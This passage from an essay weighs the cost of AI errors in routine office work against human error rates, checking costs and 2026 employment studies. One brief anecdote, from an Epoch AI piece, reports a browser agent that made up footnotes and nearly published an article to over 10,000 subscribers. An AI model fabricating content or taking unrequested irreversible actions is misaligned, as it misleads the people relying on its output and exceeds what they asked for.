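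If a fault persists, repeated sampling is more likely to catch it. If ten prescriptions are wrong every month, six monthly samples have about a 0.2% chance of missing them all. If only one is wrong each month, a full year of monthly samples still has a 28% chance of missing them all.

These figures assume the reviewer recognises every mistake. Garza and colleagues cite error rates of 16% to 30% for human inspection in other fields. If the physician overlooks one wrong prescription in five, the chance of finding none of the ten rises from 35% to 43%. The acne reviewers look at a prescription the system has already written, which is closer to checking by eye than to typing everything twice.

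Utah's other rule, reviewing every case with a side effect, can catch mistakes the sample misses if patients notice them. A patient whose cream irritates their skin will probably complain, but one whose cream does nothing may just stop using it. Similarly, suppliers are more likely to complain when an office underpays them than when it pays them twice.

### Scattered slips and repeated misreadings

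People's mistakes are often scattered. *Text data extraction for a prospective, research-focused data mart* reports that typists entering lung-test records made six errors in 1,100 data points, even with double entry: two record numbers, two dates, a height and a patient's sex. A program that extracted the same data from text gave perfectly reproducible results for all 100 cases, and the researchers went on to use the approach on tens of thousands of records. It could do this because the text had a fixed structure, unlike invoices from hundreds of suppliers.

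But human errors sometimes cluster. *Development of a data collection and management system in West Africa* reports error counts from four research sites, excluding cases where both typists made the same mistake. At one site, staff made 400 errors in the records of 1,868 people. These affected 17% of the records, close to the roughly 19% expected if errors fell at random. At another site, staff made 23,099 errors in 1,492 records. Random errors would have left almost no record untouched, but 56% had no errors and the rest averaged 35 each.

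People can also repeat a costly misunderstanding. *Coded data quality for Casemix payment* describes a hospital that stood to lose nearly A$8 million in funding because its coders had made one error many times in an expensive category, even though its error rate was slightly lower than average.

A single misunderstanding can cause more errors when AI does the work than when people share it. Suppose ten clerks share 1,000 invoices, including 20 credit notes, and one clerk doesn't know how to book credit notes. That clerk will get about two wrong, an error rate of 0.2% across all the invoices. If a single model processes all 1,000 and books credit notes incorrectly, it will get all 20 wrong, an error rate of 2%. Every other office that uses the model with similar instructions will make the same mistake.

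Typing the invoices twice would expose most of the first clerk's mistakes, because the other nine clerks know the rule. A second run of the model would probably repeat the mistakes it made in the first run.

Once somebody finds a model's repeated mistake, it is easier to fix than a typist's scattered ones. If one credit note in a sample is wrong, the office can pull out the other 19, correct the model's instructions and rerun the notes the same day. Finding a date that a typist got wrong on invoice 412 doesn't help the office find the next one. Checking a few documents of every kind, as Utah's revised rule does for groups of drugs, therefore works well for a model. For typists, a random sample of each person's work is usually more useful.

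People and machines tend to make different mistakes, so each can check the other. In a Brazilian health survey, staff typed every questionnaire into a database and a scanner read the same forms. In the first comparison, 2.67% of the answers didn't match, and staff resolved the differences by checking the paper forms (*A Nationwide Evaluation of the Prevalence of Human Papillomavirus in Brazil*).

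An office could have a model and a clerk enter the same invoices separately, then compare their entries. If the clerk gets 14 invoices in 1,000 wrong, the model gets ten wrong and their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong on an average of only 0.14 invoices, and somebody will have to settle about 24 disagreements. Having a clerk enter every invoice would cancel the saving from using the model, but the clerk could enter only a sample of 100. Typing those invoices without seeing the model's entries would take longer than looking the entries over, but Barchard and Pace's experiment suggests that the clerk would find far more of the mistakes.

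## Which routine intellectual work can be automated at these error rates?

An AI system that makes twice as many mistakes as a clerk can still be cheaper overall, because it costs much less to run. Whether it is depends mainly on how much damage a mistake does and how much it costs to catch one.

### The cost of one item

For a single item, such as an invoice, the average cost of having an AI system do the work is

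c + qv + e(1 − qd)L,

where c is the running cost, q the share of items that somebody checks, v the cost of a check, e the error rate, d the share of errors that a check catches, and L the average loss from an error that nobody catches. Checks catch a share qd of all errors, so e(1 − qd) is the chance that an item is wrong and stays wrong. For a person with wage cost w and error rate h, whose work nobody checks, the average cost is

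w + hL.

Suppose, using invented figures, that an AI costs $0.10 per item and gets 2% wrong, while a person costs $4 and gets 1% wrong. If each uncaught error costs $50, the total cost per item is $0.10 + 2% × $50 = $1.10 for the AI and $4.50 for the person. If each uncaught error costs $1,000, the totals are $20.10 for the AI and $14 for the person. At that error cost, having somebody check every AI entry for $1 and catch 90% of the errors would reduce the AI's total to $3.10.

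The office could also check the person's work, so the table applies the same $1 check to both.

| Loss from an uncaught error | AI, unchecked | AI, checked | Person, unchecked | Person, checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $0.30 | $1.12 | $4.10 | $5.01 |
| $50 | $1.10 | $1.20 | $4.50 | $5.05 |
| $1,000 | $20.10 | $3.10 | $14.00 | $6.00 |
| $10,000 | $200.10 | $21.10 | $104.00 | $15.00 |

Without checks, the AI is cheaper as long as L, the cost of an error, is below (w − c)/(e − h), which is $390 here. If both the AI's and the person's work is checked, the limit rises to $3,900. Above the limit, the person's lower error rate is worth more than the saving in wages. If the AI makes no more mistakes than the person, which may already be true of typing from tidy forms, it is cheaper whatever an error costs.

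The comparison depends heavily on two invented figures, the clerk's cost of $4 per invoice and the reviewer's 90% catch rate. A clerk who costs $30 an hour and takes three minutes per invoice costs only $1.50 per invoice. At a loss of $1,000, the checked AI would then be $0.40 cheaper than the checked clerk, instead of $2.90. The 90% catch rate is also optimistic for a quick look. In Barchard and Pace's typing experiment, checking by eye was not significantly better than typing once without checking. If the reviewer catches only 30% of the errors, the checked AI costs $15.10, more than an unchecked clerk.

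### Choosing what to check

Each check costs v and saves edL on average. If the office picks items at random, it should therefore check all of them or none, apart from a small sample to measure the error rate. In the example, checking everything saves money once an uncaught error costs more than about $56.

Checking only some items makes sense when the office knows which ones are risky. An item is worth checking if its chance of being wrong exceeds v/(dL), where v is the cost of a check, d is the share of errors the check catches, and L is the loss from an uncaught error. With a $1 check that catches 90% of errors, the threshold is 2.2% for a $50 loss and 0.11% for a $1,000 loss.

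Potential losses may vary much more than error rates. Suppose an uncaught error would cost $50 on 990 invoices and $95,000 on the other ten. The average potential loss is still about $1,000, and checking all 1,000 invoices still costs $3.10 per invoice in total. Checking only the ten large ones lowers the total to $3.00 per invoice and requires a hundredth of the checks. Offices that require a second signature on large payments already do this.

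An office can also make an agent's errors much less harmful, though no less frequent, by letting it save drafts but not publish them, or prepare payments but not release them. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), a researcher asked a browser agent to move a finished article to a newsletter site. The agent made up the footnotes, and at one point its cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the article to more than 10,000 subscribers.

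### The cost of repair

Somebody has to correct the errors that a check catches. If each repair costs R, the AI's cost per item rises by eqdR. When a clerk redoes each wrong item for $4, repairs add 7 cents per item at a 2% error rate and $1.44 at a 40% error rate. At the 40% rate, with a $50 loss and a check on every item, repairs raise the AI's cost from $3.10 to $4.54, slightly more than the person's $4.50.

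Even so, a very unreliable system can save money if its failures are obvious. Suppose the check catches every error and a clerk redoes every failed item correctly. The average cost per item is then c + v + ew, which is less than w if the AI's success rate is above (c + v)/w. The AI has to get more than 27.5% of items right if each check costs $1, and more than 77.5% if each check costs $3.

Mistakes take the most work to repair when they are small and scattered. The Epoch AI researcher also had Claude Opus 4.5 draft an article from survey results and gave it about forty comments over two rounds. The draft still had so many small errors that the researcher preferred to rewrite it from scratch, which would have meant doing all the writing on top of the review. A ledger with 30 wrong entries is easy to repair if a list shows where they are, but perhaps not worth repairing if somebody has to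 find them.

### Cheap errors and cheap checks

Some work needs no routine checking because errors do little harm. Examples are sorting support tickets by topic, tagging survey answers and taking notes at internal meetings. If a ticket goes to the wrong team, somebody forwards it. If each error loses $10, an AI system that got 20% of items wrong would still cost only $2.10 per item, including $2 for errors.

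Other work suits AI because errors are easy to catch. *LLM's Verification Problem* (Yang, 2026) sorts tasks by how hard an answer is to check compared with how hard it is to produce. A calculator can check simple arithmetic, and anyone can click a link to see whether the page exists. Office tasks that are easy to check include matching payments to bank statement lines, comparing expense claims with receipts, and posting invoices that have a purchase order. An agent can often retry such work until it passes an automatic check.

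The error rate may also fall fastest in this group. Wei argues in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that AI is easier to train on a task when people agree on what a good answer is, can check answers quickly and in large numbers, and can rank answers from better to worse, and when the check closely tracks quality. Wei predicts that AI will solve every task that is solvable and easy to verify. The reasoning is plausible because developers can use the same check to train a model and to catch its mistakes.

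Software design also affects how much effort checking takes. Husain (2026), in *“It’s Hard to Eval” Is a Product Smell*, warns that in the worst case users have to redo the work to verify it, and advises companies to design for easy checking from the start. For invoices, a program could show each amount beside the part of the scan it came from. The clerk would then compare two numbers instead of opening a file and searching for the right line.

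### Costly errors that are hard to see

Work is hardest to hand over to AI systems when mistakes cause large losses and checking the output is unreliable or expensive. Work can be hard to verify for several reasons, which need different remedies.

| Why the error is hard to see | Example | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Checking means redoing the work | Extracting terms from long contracts | Have the AI cite the clause behind each term |
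| The result comes months later | Deciding which customers may buy on credit | Keep credit limits low until results come in |
| Competent people disagree | Assigning codes to a patient's record | Have two people code a sample to measure disagreement |
| The usual check misses this kind of error | Choosing the tax treatment of an unusual invoice | Send unusual invoices to a specialist |

The obstacle to automating the contracts is the expense of checking them. An office can pay for more checking if the contracts are valuable enough, and better software can make checking cheaper. But paying more doesn't reveal today whether a customer will default next year, and a third opinion on a patient's record may only add to the disagreement. AI will therefore probably take over work that is only expensive to check before it takes over work where nobody can yet say what the right answer is.

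When errors are very costly, it may be cheapest to have a person and an AI each do every item separately. Suppose an error costs $10,000 and somebody settles each disagreement correctly for $4. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.02% of items, and the total cost is at most about $6.22 per item. Checking the person's work instead costs $15 per item, and checking the AI's costs $21.10. But an ambiguous contract may mislead both of them, and if they make the same mistake on 0.1% of items, the cost of using both rises to about $14.

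### Chains that one error spoils

In a chain, such as a stock balance carried forward by hand or a month-end close, L is the cost of spoiling the whole chain. Suppose a chain has 100 steps, the AI gets 2% of steps wrong, and a spoiled chain costs $1,000. The AI completes 13% of chains without an error, and the average cost per chain is $877, including an expected loss of $867. An unchecked person who gets 1% of steps wrong costs more, at $1,034 per chain.

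Each check costs $1, is made immediately after the AI does the step, and catches 90% of errors. Checking half the steps in the chain reduces the expected loss to $671, and checking all of them reduces it to $181. The first 50 checks therefore save about $200 and the next 50 save about $490. In a batch, every check saves the same amount on average, but checking only part of a chain is often poor value because an error in an unchecked step can still spoil the whole chain.

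With all 100 checks, the chain costs $291, plus about $7 for repairs. Breaking up the chain by having a spreadsheet recompute the balance may be even cheaper.

### Does unreliability slow automation?

One view is that AI systems make too many mistakes to work without people, so automation will be slow. The argument is strongest for long tasks. Suppose an agent repeats a task until it passes a free and perfect check, and its chance of success halves with every H hours of human work that the task would take, as in Ord's constant-rate model. A task of t hours then takes 2^(t/H) attempts on average. If the agent costs a per hour of task length for each attempt and a person costs b per hour, the agent is cheaper when

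a × t × 2^(t/H) < b × t, or t < H × log₂(b/a).

If b is ten times a, the limit is 3.3H. Making the agent ten times cheaper doubles the limit to 6.6H, but another tenfold price cut raises it only by half, to 10H. Improving reliability enough to double H always doubles the limit. Real agents do worse than this on tasks they fail every time. For a three-minute invoice, however, t is so small compared with H that repeated attempts add almost nothing to the cost.

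The opposing view is that partial automation already saves money, because checking work takes much less time than doing it. In the example with a $1,000 loss, checking and repairs take $1.07 of labour per item instead of $4. If clerks earn the same wage for both kinds of work, an office with ten clerks entering invoices would still need about three to check and correct the automated entries.

The two views are compatible if they describe different work. The first fits long projects that take a lot of effort to check, and the second fits short items that take little. They differ on how much office work is of each kind, which nobody has measured well. Tasks are also only parts of a job. According to the Epoch AI article, people will probably move on to the tasks AI still can't do, which are hard to foresee.

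Genre and Parpais (2026) report that 67% of French firms with at least 20 employees used generative AI at the start of 2026, and that 31% of those users had already seen productivity gains. Their survey covered industry, construction and services other than retail and wholesale. A lack of use cases was the main obstacle to using more AI for 38% of the firms. This is weak evidence that reliability isn't the only limit, because a manager who tried AI on invoices and found too many mistakes might also say that the firm has no use for it.

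### What falling prices change

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. They tracked the cheapest way to reach each score on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill for Epoch AI. Scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test cost 30 cents per question in January 2025 and, less than 18 months later, 0.04 cents.

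The decline is fastest just after AI first reaches a given score, at 75-fold a year, and slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. The slower rate is probably the better estimate for invoices, since models have been able to read them for years. Other estimates vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one study that found annual declines of 10-fold to 1,000-fold, depending on the level of performance, and another that found 24.5-fold on one mathematics test and 3.23-fold on a harder one.

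For short items, cheaper models save little directly. A 13-fold cut would reduce the AI's running cost from $0.10 to less than a cent, but the total for a checked item with a $1,000 loss would fall only from $3.10 to $3.01. A reader named Mira made this point in a comment on Roodman and Bye's article, expecting the price of finished work to fall much more slowly than the price of benchmark answers because it includes retries, checks and human approval. Another reader asked how much of the decline in AI prices comes from companies selling at a loss.

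Cheaper models would matter much more if they could do the checking. If a model could do the $1 check as well as a person and its price then fell 13-fold, the check would cost 8 cents and the total would drop to $2.08. Nearly all of that would be the expected loss from errors the check misses. A second 8-cent check that caught half of those errors would reduce the total to $1.16, but if it missed the same errors as the first, it would not reduce the expected loss.

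### Employment figures from 2026

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found no widespread job losses, which might appear if AI were already replacing routine office workers. The paper used US payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month and compared occupations by exposure, a measure of how much of the work a language model could affect. From November 2022 to June 2026, employment grew by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations and 6% overall.

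Young workers did much worse. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed group was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest. Employers mainly hired fewer young people and did not lay off more of them. The decline was concentrated in occupations where people use AI mostly to automate tasks. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI may be taking over "checkable, process-intensive tasks" that used to justify hiring beginners, which is what one would expect from the cost comparison.

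The paper doesn't claim to show that AI caused the gap. Accounting for education shrinks the gap, some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a smaller gap. In response to an earlier version, which reported a 16% decline, Iscenko and Millet (2026) argued that blaming AI was a mistake. The revised paper counters one alternative explanation, higher interest rates, by showing that the gap kept widening long after rates peaked.

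French data show a similar pattern. *Generative AI*, an October 2026 Banque de France study by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* gives the study's figure as 75,000 fewer permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. But fewer contracts also ended, and firms that used AI intensively did not differ significantly from others in total employment. Fewer hires and fewer departures could also mean that workers were staying in their jobs because the job market was weak.

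Canadian evidence on AI's effect on employment is mixed. Statistics Canada's *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026) found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025 regardless of exposure to AI. MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* reports that a newer study by the agency also found little sign of an AI effect. But the Bank of Canada found that unemployed workers were having more trouble finding jobs in highly exposed occupations, although workers in those occupations lost or left their jobs at about the same rate as others. According to The Logic, the gap in job-finding rates between the most and least exposed workers grew from 2.2 percentage points in 2015–2019 to 13.9 in 2025. The bank's researchers cautioned that AI may not be the only cause.

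Even if AI caused all of these changes, the figures couldn't show whether reliability limits automation. Firms could be hiring fewer beginners because a reliable AI does their work, or because an unreliable one writes first drafts and experienced staff catch its mistakes. Employment could be stable because AI makes too many errors, because firms have been slow to adopt it, or because cheaper work has led customers to order more.

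Exposure scores don't show which routine work can be automated at these error rates, because they don't measure how often AI gets a task wrong, how much harm an error does or how easily somebody can catch it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues come closest by separating occupations that rely on written, teachable knowledge from those that rely on experience. Employment of young workers fell in the first group. But work that relies on written knowledge, such as tax law, isn't always easy to check, and a single bookkeeping job can include both matching bank transactions and answering difficult tax questions.

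A better test would compare tasks that are equally exposed to AI but take different amounts of work to check. If reliability limits automation, hours of human work should fall first on the tasks that are easiest to check. Payroll data don't show how long staff spend doing, checking and correcting each kind of task, so firms would have to record it.
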